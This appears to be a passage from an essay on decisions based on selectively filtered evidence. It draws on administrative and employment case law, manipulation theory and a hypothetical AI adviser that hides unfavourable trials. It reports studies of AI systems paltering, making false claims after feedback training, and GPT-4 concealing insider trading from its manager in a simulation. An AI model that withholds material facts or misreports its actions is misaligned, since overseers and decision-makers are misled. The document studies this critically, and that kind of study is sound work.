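In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Secretary of Agriculture's order and said that he should never have had to answer questions about how he reached it. Lawyers cannot cross-examine a judge about how he reached a verdict, and Justice Frankfurter thought that officials doing similar work deserved the same protection.

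This makes the 1936 rule hard to enforce. An official must consider the evidence, but the people affected usually can't ask her whether she did. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed officials to be questioned in some cases, including after a strong showing of bad faith. That might help someone who already has evidence against a partisan adviser, but not someone who only suspects the file was incomplete.

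The 1941 case also involved missing evidence. Two cooperative companies had accepted the Secretary's lower rates in 1933, and the agencies wanted to see the annual reports that these companies had filed with his department. The examiner refused because he thought he had no authority to order their release. The majority said that the agencies should have asked the Secretary to authorise their release, and that it was now too late to complain. Justice Roberts, dissenting, objected that the Secretary had refused to consider data in his own possession about how firms had fared under his rates.

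Roberts had a point. The majority excused the Secretary's lack of evidence about the lower rates because the agencies had kept charging the higher ones, but the two cooperatives had not. The majority's answer also works only if the people affected know that a document exists. An objector who had never heard of the other seven trials could not have asked the agency head to look at them.

### A briefing that left out a uranium deposit

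Australia's High Court dealt more directly with an incomplete briefing in a 1986 land rights case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (described in Wentworth, 1986). A mining company, Peko-Wallsend, had found a rich uranium deposit in the eastern corner of an area of the Northern Territory called the Barote block. Its witness gave vague answers to a land commissioner, who understood that the deposit was in the centre of the block. The commissioner recommended giving certain land, including the eastern corner, to a trust for its traditional Aboriginal owners, thinking that this would do the mining companies limited harm.

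Peko then told the minister where the deposit was and asked him to leave that land out of the grant. The minister postponed the decision. After two changes of minister and a change of government, the new minister, Mr Holding, approved the grant, relying on a departmental summary that did not mention the deposit or any of Peko's letters.

The High Court unanimously ruled against him. The statute required the minister to consider the harm a grant might do, and Peko's letters corrected a serious mistake about that harm. According to a passage reproduced in the digest *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, ministers cannot read everything and may rely on summaries that leave out insignificant facts. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary, and so never learns of a material fact he must consider, has not decided according to law.

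Justice Mason said that a matter is material only if the statute obliges the decider, expressly or by implication, to consider it, and if omitting it could have affected the decision. The decider can usually choose how much weight to give it. Justice Brennan added that she need not recall every detail, only the "salient facts which give shape and substance to the matter". The failure of half the trials would surely be a salient fact about the product.

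According to Wentworth, Brennan thought that Holding could have lawfully refused to consider Peko's information, because the company had given no adequate reason for keeping it from the commissioner. He could also have decided on broad policy grounds that the deposit made no difference. But Holding did neither, because he did not know about the information. This reasoning counts against the sincere adviser. The unfavourable trials may deserve no weight, but under Brennan's approach that is the agency head's decision, and her adviser can only recommend it.

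The Court didn't have to find out why the summary omitted the deposit. The minister would have failed to consider the deposit whether an official had hidden it to get the grant through or had never opened Peko's letters.

### Whether the officials' knowledge counts as the minister's

Chief Justice Gibbs and Justice Brennan both treated Holding as if he knew what his department knew. Lawyers call this "constructive knowledge". It counted against his decision, because if he knew about the deposit and the law required him to consider it, he had broken the law by failing to do so. Brennan reasoned that part of a department's job is to draw the minister's attention to the important facts, so its failure to do this could not protect the decision.

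The British government later tried to use officials' knowledge as a defence. In *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), the claimants challenged two bans on kava-kava, a herbal remedy for anxiety, one covering medicines and the other food. They said that ministers had approved the bans without knowing that a leading expert, Professor Ernst, opposed them and had published a meta-analysis supporting his view. The government answered that it was enough that its officials knew. The lower court accepted this argument, but the Court of Appeal rejected it.

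Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor, R (on the application of)* summarises the appeal judges' reasoning. English law lets civil servants make many decisions in a minister's name, under a principle from the 1943 case *Carltona*. An official who decides for the minister can use his own knowledge. But if the minister makes the decision personally, she must know enough to take account of everything the law makes relevant. The judges drew on the Australian decision for this conclusion. They also rejected the idea that a minister has considered advice merely because her department received it.

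The government still won, because the minister who signed the order on medicines knew that Ernst disagreed and had read a summary of his objections. She did not need to know every detail of his research. On this reasoning, one accurate line about the bad trials might have been enough for the agency head too.

The government had not shown the court the ministerial briefing. Both sides agreed to rely on an official's description of it, but the judges said they would otherwise have insisted on seeing it. The digest *National Association of Health Stores and Another, Regina (on the Application of)* quotes their explanation that an honest witness often understands a document differently from the court. A court that had only the government's description would be depending on somebody else's selection, just as the minister had. Asking for the document also avoids much of the difficulty in the American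 cases, because an objector who can compare the agency head's packet with the laboratory's file doesn't need to ask her what she was thinking.

In 2022, Mr Justice Holgate applied the same requirement to the UK's plan for cutting carbon emissions. He ruled the plan unlawful because the minister had not received the information he needed, as Local Government Lawyer's *Government Net Zero Strategy in breach of Climate Change Act* reports. According to BrightVibes, officials had worked out how much individual policies would contribute, but left this out of the briefing on which the minister, Greg Hands, approved the plan.

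### Honest managers and hidden motives

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a decider who had made some enquiries herself. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors were hostile to his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning. The other later reported that he had broken the terms of the warning by leaving his desk without telling a supervisor, which Staub denied. Linda Buck, the head of human resources, relied on this report, looked at his personnel file and dismissed him. Staub told her the first supervisor had invented the accusation behind the warning, but Buck did not raise this with that supervisor.

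Nobody claimed that Buck was hostile to reservists. American lawyers call someone in her position a "cat's paw", after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. An appeals court had ruled for the hospital because Buck had looked beyond what the supervisors told her. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to military service, does something intended to get an employee punished and it is a sufficiently direct cause of the punishment. Buck's use of her own judgement did not prevent the supervisors' actions from being such a cause, because an event can have more than one. Her enquiries would have protected the hospital if they had shown that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from what the supervisors had said.

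Staub said the accusations were false, but the Court's rule does not seem to require a false report. A supervisor who disliked reservists might truthfully report every time Staub was late and never mention that Staub's colleagues were late just as often. If the supervisor did this to get Staub dismissed, and succeeded, the hospital could be liable.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019). Kamal Jhuti told her line manager that a colleague seemed to be breaking the rules on customer discounts. The line manager pressured her to withdraw the allegation, then built a misleading record of poor performance. Another manager, Pauline Vickers, had to decide whether to dismiss Jhuti, who was off sick, and the two never met. When Vickers asked the line manager about the allegation, he told her that Jhuti had withdrawn it and showed her Jhuti's email withdrawing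 it. The email was genuine but gave a false picture. Vickers honestly concluded that Jhuti was bad at her job and dismissed her.

British law makes it automatically unfair to dismiss someone for whistleblowing, and courts usually find the reason for a dismissal by asking what was in the decider's mind. Vickers, who made the decision, had only poor performance in mind. But Lord Wilson held that if someone above the employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed for one reason, and hides it behind an invented reason that the decider adopts, the court must treat the hidden reason as the reason for the dismissal.

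Both rulings concern people with authority over the employee, whereas the agency head's adviser works for her. Wanting a product approved is also not in itself an unlawful motive. But in both cases the judges accepted that someone else's purpose can count as the reason for a decision, even if the decider didn't share it or know about it.

### When following a score counts as deciding

European data protection law gives people rights against decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. The EU Court of Justice limited this tactic in its *SCHUFA* judgment (case C-634/21, 2023).

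SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give details. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information. The court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

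In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests. People could learn from such an explanation which of their data had influenced the result. That is part of what the agency head needed to know about her reports.

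Neither ruling says how much a human has to do before a decision stops being automated. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An official who reads only what a system has selected for her would fail the second requirement, however carefully she reads it. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act does not say that the human must have seen all the evidence.

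Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on their output, and disregard or reverse that output. This does not guarantee that an overseer will learn what a system left out, and she can hardly reverse a recommendation for reasons she has never seen. The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

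### Comparing the tests

The table shows which versions of the agency case each test would cover if courts extended it to product approvals. For the announced variant, the table assumes the agency head approves without asking for the rest of the file.

| Test | Partisan | Sincere | Careless | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did she fail to consider a material fact? (*Peko-Wallsend*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
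| Did an unlawful motive behind the advice help cause the decision? (*Staub*) | Only if the law forbids his motive | No | No | Only if the law forbids his motive |
| Did an invented reason hide the real one? (*Jhuti*) | Probably | Probably not | No | No |
| Did she rely heavily on the result she received? (*SCHUFA*) | Depends on her usual practice | Depends on her usual practice | Depends on her usual practice | Depends on her usual practice |

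The materiality test is the easiest to apply, since it needs only the packet, the file and the statute, and it is the only one that reliably covers careless advisers. But it might not help if eight of the ten trials were favourable, because the agency head would have approved on the full record and a court might say that omitting the two bad trials could not have affected her decision. Judges are cautious about this argument, because accepting it too readily means making the official's decision for her. In the kava-kava case, the Court of Appeal referred to an earlier warning against denying a remedy merely because the proper procedure would have led to the same result.

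A motive test could still apply to the eight favourable trials, but the motive would be hard to prove. Staub and Jhuti had a history with the people who reported on them, but a member of the public who objects to a product may know nothing about the agency head's adviser.

Under *Staub*, the decider's own enquiries matter only if they give her grounds that do not depend on the biased source. Rereading the three reports for a week would not have made the agency head any more independent of her adviser, but one call to the laboratory would have helped.

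The reliance test has the opposite weakness to the motive test. An official can fail it for following an adviser because he is nearly always right. Another official can pass it if she usually ignores a bad adviser but follows him when he misleads her. The test is better suited to data protection law, which deals with routine processing of many people's cases, than to a single approval.

### Invalid decisions and liable people

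A court can set aside an official decision without blaming anyone for it. The people affected usually get a new decision, which may not be the one they want. The High Court did not order Holding to compensate Peko, and he remained free to make the same grant after considering the deposit properly. The livestock agencies had the order against them declared void in 1938, but lost three years later when the Secretary set the same rates by a better procedure.

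A decision can also take effect even when someone is liable for it. Proctor Hospital was liable for firing Staub, and Jhuti's dismissal was unfair, but Staub and Jhuti each still lost their job. In both cases the employer was liable although the manager who made the decision had acted honestly. *SCHUFA* differs because the Court was deciding which company had to comply with data protection rules, not whether the refusal of a loan was void.

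If the product in the agency case injured someone, a court could therefore find the approval invalid without holding anyone liable, or let the approval stand and still award damages against the adviser. The injured person would have to show that whoever she sued owed her a legal duty, and public bodies often have some protection against such claims. If several people were liable for the same loss, many legal systems would let her recover all of it from any one of them, but only once. Anyone who paid more than their share could then claim from the others. The total compensation is therefore fixed, unlike the total moral blame (see "Who answers for the decision").

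### Legal attribution and self-government

The legal tests resemble some of the philosophers' views. *Peko-Wallsend* is like the Standard View, on which an undisclosed deal-breaker undermines a decision regardless of how it went missing. *Jhuti* is closer to Taylor, who thinks a decision stops being someone's own when another person uses deception to direct it. These resemblances do not show that courts have worked out which view is right for which kind of decision.

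However, courts attribute decisions and knowledge to people for practical purposes. Gibbs and Brennan treated Holding as knowing about the deposit, though he did not know and neither judge thought he did. Under *Carltona*, an official's decision is legally the minister's even if the minister has never heard of it and so plainly did not direct it. The Court of Justice attributed a decision to SCHUFA partly because borrowers would otherwise have had less protection. None of these rulings depends on a theory of what it takes to direct one's own choice.

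The results also vary with the statute. Suppose one country's law requires the agency head to consider every trial, while another's lets her approve any product she thinks promising. If she approves a product on the same three reports in both countries, her decision may be invalid in the first and valid in the second. But her reading, her reasoning and her adviser's conduct are the same in both, so it is hard to believe that she governed her choice in only one of them.

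## When an AI system selects the evidence

Suppose the agency head's adviser is an AI system. It has the laboratory's ten reports, writes her briefing from three favourable ones and does not mention the other seven. Defenders of the Standard View would treat this approval like the others, because they think she loses control when she lacks a deal-breaker, whatever kept it from her. Taylor's test is harder to apply because he thinks someone takes over a decision by intending to control it and succeeding. Applying it here requires deciding whether an AI system can intend anything and, if it can't, whose intention counts.

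A system might send those three reports for different reasons. The company that supplies it may have instructed it to get products approved (the instructed system). Perhaps nobody wanted approvals, but the company trained the system on officials' ratings of its briefings, and officials preferred briefings that made approval look easy (the trained system). Or the system might rely mostly on the beginning of any file it summarises, and the laboratory might file its favourable results first (the positional system).

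### Whose purpose the selection serves

The positional system has no goal concerning the product, but it sends three favourable reports whenever the file contains them. With the numbers from "Working out what the selection changed", the agency head would approve 91% of the time, the same rate as with the partisan adviser, so an investigator can't infer a purpose from the approval rate. Changing the agency head's standard is more informative. If she demands 80% confidence, the partisan adviser finds a fourth favourable report, while the positional system still sends three and she refuses.

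A system that adapted as the partisan adviser does would have a goal in at least one sense. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attribute intentions to AI systems on roughly this basis. They consider the outcomes a system prioritises, which they call its "effective intent", and how it represents reality internally. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, by contrast, had earlier argued that only the designers' intent matters, because AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense.

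A thermostat also adjusts its output to reach a set temperature, and few people would say it intends the room to be warm. But a system that gets approvals from officials with different standards has to take account of what each of them needs to see. The partisan adviser controlled the agency head in the same way, and it is hard to see how the adviser's awareness of doing so gave him any more control. So an adaptive system could plausibly take a decision away from somebody even if it is the wrong kind of thing to blame.

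Anyone who denies that machines have purposes can look to the purposes of the people behind the system. This is easy with the instructed system. The company meant to get approvals, and the agency head approved because of what its system did. The company need not have heard of this particular product, because it had instructed the system to get everything approved. The trained system is a harder case because the company wanted satisfied customers, not approvals. If only people's purposes count, nobody directed the agency head's decision, and Taylor would have to say that she governed it. Yet if the system had learned to adapt to each official's standard, it would steer her as effectively as the partisan adviser did.

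Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt see a similar problem in social media recommendations that maximise engagement. According to Jongepier and Klenk in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, they argue that this kind of manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement, as in collective action, and that nobody can trace it to one agent's intentions.

### Being manipulated without a manipulator

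Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids the question of intention by starting with the person influenced. Acting manipulatively depends on what the influencer does and why, but being manipulated depends on how the influenced person's behaviour came about. Klenk thinks that behaviour counts as manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way.

Klenk's main example is Othello, whom Iago deceives into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Whatever is wrong with Othello's state of mind would still be wrong if Iago had been a machine. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, his story would be tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. An injustice somewhere in the history of a state of mind is also not enough to make it a product of manipulation. In an example borrowed from Enoch, a hostage develops a passion for the piano because the cellar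 where she is held contains almost nothing else, and her passion is not a product of manipulation.

On this account, the agency head is manipulated in the cases of the instructed and trained systems, provided that she was entitled to a fair briefing. The case of the positional system is less clear, since a quirk of summarising may be more like Othello's bad dream than like Iago. Klenk does allow injustices without a present culprit, such as women in the 1970s lacking the shared vocabulary to make sense of sexual harassment. But he also accepts that low bridges manipulate the citizens they keep away from a public beach. "Manipulated" seems the wrong word here, because the bridges block people's way without affecting how they think.

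Klenk's account can't replace Taylor's test, because Klenk thinks people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. It can show that the agency head has a complaint, but not that she lost control of the decision.

Klenk holds that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons. This seems to make every machine a manipulator, since machines may not care about anything. Klenk once argued that technology's inability to care supported this conclusion, but he is no longer sure, because the term "manipulator" may not apply to something that can't care. According to Jongepier and Klenk, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that we could also talk as if machines manipulate us without claiming that they literally do.

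| System | Who directed the decision, if machines can have purposes | Who directed it, if only people can | Was the agency head manipulated, on Klenk's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | The company, perhaps jointly with the system | The company | Yes |
| Trained | The system, if it adapts to get approvals | The agency head | Yes |
| Positional | The agency head | The agency head | Unclear |

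### Whether a machine could avoid manipulating people

A developer who wants a system that doesn't manipulate people needs a way to specify what counts as manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that manipulation is a sharp category. He argues that people consider a choice manipulated when they trace it to somebody else's free will instead of the chooser's own. If Bob deceives someone about what a button does and she presses it, people say it happened because of what Bob wanted.

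This view treats free will as a starting point with no causes. Byrnes thinks nothing like that exists, and that the idea would make less sense to a machine the better it could predict people. He also thinks the choice of words partly expresses approval or disapproval, since people tend to call an influence "counsel" if it seems good and "manipulation" if it seems bad.

Byrnes considers several attempts at a more exact definition. One would penalise an AI for making a person want something different from what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want. Another would have the AI supply information without trying to influence what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this has considerable merit, but objects that an AI can't explain something unfamiliar without caring whether the listener understands it, and that people's beliefs and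 desires are entangled.

One commenter on the post is more optimistic, suggesting that a general intelligence probably solves problems by dividing them among its parts, which would work only if the parts avoided manipulating one another. If so, there may be a natural definition of manipulation to discover. Byrnes replies that human minds don't consist of separate modules in that way.

His argument is strongest for advice that changes people's goals. The agency head wants to approve products that probably work, and that goal never changes. In her case, a developer could use a narrower rule and have the system choose the briefing that brings her confidence closest to what the full record supports, rather than the one most likely to get her approval. Distinguishing these two aims doesn't require a theory of free will. A system that follows the rule selects evidence for its effect on her beliefs,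 as Byrnes thinks a good explainer must, but doesn't aim to get her approval.

However, few real files are as simple as ten equally informative trials, so the system would have to judge what the record supports. That would put it in the sincere adviser's position. A developer could address this by also requiring every briefing to state the number of trials and how many went badly.

### Experiments on systems that persuade with facts

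Few experiments have tested whether AI systems steer people using only true claims. Most of the research is on persuasion in general, where true and false claims are mixed.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with AI language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as possible, it moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy they tried, such as storytelling. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions.

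Many of these claims were false. The researchers rated 81% of them accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. But the share tended to be lower where the models were most persuasive. For example, telling one version of GPT-4o to supply facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for facts. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The control group also had no persuasive conversation, rather than a balanced one, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from hearing one side and how much came from learning something.

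Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. They also wrote more, averaging 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers restricted an AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

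Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied or made things up. These results don't isolate the effect of true but selected claims either. But they suggest how a system could do more with three reports than the partisan adviser could, by drawing dozens of accurate, favourable claims from them. The agency head might then become more confident than three trials justify.

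This extrapolates from online conversations about politics to an official's briefing. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that would matter little if the agency head made her decision the same day.

### Experiments closer to selected truth

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) counts misleading but technically true statements separately from false ones. Human and AI persuaders tried to get people to choose particular answers. Misleading truths were less common than falsehoods, but in one analysis they were associated with 1.58 times higher odds of success, after allowing for other features of the conversation. In another analysis, only flattery predicted success. The judges who labelled the statements agreed less about misleading ones than about any other kind. The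 result is also a correlation, so the misleading statements may not have caused the success.

Liang and colleagues studied paltering more directly. In their 1,200 invented shopping scenarios, an AI assistant has information about the products' features, while the customer sees only the prices. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. Paltering rose by 57.8% after the training. Before the training, paltering lowered the value of the customer's choice by 0.49 on the researchers' scale, about as much as making an unverified claim did. Afterwards the reduction was 0.89, more than for any other misleading technique they measured.

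The same training led to more false statements. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, one model claimed the product had it in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. The analysis of harm had no separate category for outright falsehoods, so false claims in the same replies may have caused some of the damage attributed to paltering. An AI model also did the labelling. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another.

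These assistants resemble the trained system. Nobody asked them to mislead customers, and measurements of their internal estimates suggest that they still mostly tracked the truth but had stopped reporting it. In another test, paltering rose by 9.7% when the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. An agency that uses a system supplied by a company with an interest in approvals can expect a similar conflict.

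Summaries can change a text's tone or emphasis without any such pressure. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. About 22% of the summaries differed in tone from the original. Most of these changes were to or from neutral, and a summary's wording can change the tone as well as what it leaves out. About 6% of the summaries matched the beginning of the text noticeably better than the middle, which makes the positional system realistic, although the problem seems fairly uncommon. The researchers did not measure what readers decided after reading the summaries.

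Search engine experiments provide a better test of selection. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters search results about the candidates in a real election. Every group could open the same pages, but the order favoured different candidates. By their measure, a biased order could shift voting preferences by 20% or more. The groups saw different facts only if their members chose to open different pages, whereas the agency head can't open the seven missing reports.

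There is no comparable figure yet for AI briefings. *First Impressions* (2026) has part of the design needed to produce one. It varies the slant of an AI summary, the slant of customer reviews, and which of them people read first. A test for officials would keep every statement true, vary only which reports the summary draws on, and compare the officials' decisions with those of people who had the whole file.

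### Reports to supervisors and developers' rules

Researchers have also found AI systems leaving important facts out of reports to the people in charge of them, at least in simulations. In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to make money. The model received an insider tip about a merger and often traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. In its reports to its manager, it usually left out the tip and gave false reasons for the trade instead, so this isn't a pure case of omission. GPT-4 is also an old model now. But a manager who judged the trade from such a report would have been in much the same position as the agency head.

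Two leading developers have published rules against this kind of conduct. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits intentionally creating false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings". Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a possible form of steering. Under the Spec, a model also lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. This is close to the materiality test in *Peko-Wallsend*, except that the Australian court did not ask whether anybody had withheld the information deliberately.

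That difference matters for the positional system, because neither developer's rule clearly covers a system that unintentionally omits evidence. Both developers also let businesses that build on their models keep some instructions confidential, so an official may not be able to see what her adviser has been told to do. Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

### Gaps in responsibility

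In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behavior. But a learning machine can change its behavior as it operates, in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. Blaming them would therefore be unfair, and the machine can't be held responsible instead. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

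At the agency, a person still makes the final decision, so there is a gap in responsibility only if she has an excuse too. With the trained system, she might have one, because she may have had no reason to ask about other trials. The company may also have neither intended nor foreseen the selection. A careless human adviser who sent the same briefing would have been to blame for negligence, but a system that does his job can't be blamed.

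The company could have known that briefings of this kind were likely without predicting this particular one, which weakens its excuse. The results of Liang and colleagues are public, so a company that trains a system on officials' ratings has reason to check whether the system palters. If it doesn't check, it is in the same position as the driver who never has his brakes tested. Klenk likewise thinks that the people who invent and deploy technology still have to answer questions about responsibility, just as commanders do whether or not their soldiers are responsible. He also thinks that deciding who must prevent manipulation is more important than deciding whom to blame for it.

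Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned about the opposite mistake, blaming the wrong person. In a 2019 article, she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person protects the system, and often the people who built it.

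One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, after which many people blamed the operators. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve had closed. It meant only that the controls had signaled the valve to close, and the valve was stuck open. Like the agency head's three reports, the light gave accurate information that led people to a false conclusion.

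The agency head would be a moral crumple zone if she had to approve fifty briefings a day without access to the files and then took the blame for every bad product. But if she could have opened the complete file in a minute and never did, she would not be one, and having little control over how the system selected evidence would not excuse her.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on Fischer and Ravizza's work on responsiveness to reasons to propose two conditions for meaningful human control over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may hold her responsible for it.

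The agency head's reason for approving a product is that it probably works. With the positional system, as with the partisan adviser, her approvals depend very little on whether the product works, so they hardly track that reason. The instructed system responds closely to human reasons, but those reasons are the company's. The tracking condition is therefore useful only once we have decided whose reasons count. At a public agency, they should presumably be the reasons the law requires the decider to consider.

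The agency head knows she has to answer for her approvals, but she may not know how the system chooses reports. An engineer at the company may understand how it chooses them but never have heard of the agency. Tracing requires the same person to have this understanding and accept responsibility, so the agency head's signature isn't enough.

The agency could meet this condition by teaching the agency head how the system works. It could also appoint another official to test the system and answer for how it selects reports. But then the human in control of the selection would not be the one who approves the product. If that official knew the system sent only favourable reports and let it continue, she might have more control over the agency's approvals than the agency head.

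### Whether the approver should remain responsible

The best reason for leaving responsibility with the approver is that it encourages her to check. If she could escape blame by saying that the system left something out, she would have less reason to ask what was missing. Asking a system may also be easier than asking a human adviser. She can tell it to count the favourable and unfavourable trials, or to make the best case for refusing, without seeming to accuse a colleague of dishonesty. She can also give the same file to a different system and compare the briefings.

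She also has more reason to check, because she shouldn't approve on three favourable reports if the chance that bad results were hidden is above about 7%. A human adviser can earn that much trust over the years, but a system's good record may be weaker evidence after the company updates it. The experiments make it hard to be 93% sure that an untested system doesn't leave out bad results, though they don't show how often AI briefings do so.

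The main argument on the other side is that checking may not work. If the system left the bad trials out of its briefing, it may leave them out of its answer too. People often overlook missing evidence, and participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments could hardly tell which persuaders were making inaccurate claims. An agency that relies on every official to be vigilant can expect many to fail. Blaming only the officials would also give the company less reason to fix the system.

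Companies and agencies can find problems that an individual approver can't. If one system advises fifty agencies, the same flaw could affect all of them, while each approver sees only her own briefings. The company could run the system on thousands of invented files, changing only the trial results or the approver's standard, and record which reports it sends. This would show whether the system responds to the evidence and whether it changes its selection to get approvals. Nobody could do this with a human adviser, who would notice that he was reading the same file again. The tests would be less useful if the system treated invented files differently from real ones.

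The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The agency head should still have to explain her approvals, and she is to blame if she could have got the full record and had reason to ask for it. The company should answer for how its system selects reports, and the officials who bought the system for whether they tested it. Holding them responsible doesn't excuse her, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. She is excused if she had no practical way to find out what the system left out. If the agency gives her neither the file nor the time to read it, most of the blame for a bad approval belongs to the people who set up her job that way.

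## Whether the approval carries authority

Even if nobody deserves blame for a bad approval, the people it affects can ask why they should accept it. Once the agency head approves the product, the manufacturer may sell it, and a man who thinks it dangerous can't stop the sale. He didn't see the briefing or choose the adviser, but if the law gives the decision to the agency head, he is entitled to have her make it.

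His complaint is separate from hers. Even if she forgives her adviser for hiding seven reports, she can't forgive him on behalf of everyone who has to live with the product. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro similarly argue that the wrong in targeted political advertising and online disinformation goes beyond their effects on individuals.

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) treats legitimacy as a property of the whole decision-making process, not just of a single decision. A court may accept an approval as valid even though the process behind it was not legitimate.

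### A signature and a good result

On a formal view, the approval has authority because the agency head held the office and was free to refuse. The best argument for this view is that other people have to rely on approvals. A shopkeeper can check that the right official signed, but not what she had read or who chose it for her. If every hidden deal-breaker cancelled an approval, he could never be sure that he was allowed to sell the product. Taylor thinks a hidden deal-breaker can cancel consent, but consent mainly protects the person who gives it, whereas approvals exist largely for other people to act on.

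This is a good reason to treat the approval as in force until somebody overturns it, but not to leave it in force once the seven reports come to light. The decider's freedom to refuse protects the public only if she learns the facts that would give her a reason to refuse. The partisan adviser leaves her free to refuse, and he would still get the approval he wants on 91% of files.

Danaher calls people "pure instrumentalists" if they think only a procedure's results make it legitimate. They assess the procedure as a whole, so the partisan adviser can't defend his method by pointing to one product that turned out well. But suppose a more skilful adviser can tell nine times in ten whether a product works, and sends three favourable reports only when he thinks it does. Judged by results, his secret filtering would be better than the agency head's own careful reading of the full record. About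 nine in ten of the products she approved would work, and she would turn down only about a tenth of the good ones, compared with 62% when she reads the record herself.

David Estlund developed a general argument of this kind, which Danaher sets out in steps. Suppose public decisions can be judged against right answers, and some people are better than others at finding those answers. Decisions are then more likely to be legitimate if those people make them, so authority should go to a knowledgeable elite, an arrangement Estlund calls "epistocracy". Estlund rejects it because he thinks public procedures must be justifiable to people in terms they can understand. Danaher also thinks results aren't all that matters, since cruelty to witnesses might produce more accurate verdicts. But a procedure can treat everybody with respect and still lead to bad decisions, so he counts both the procedure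 and its results.

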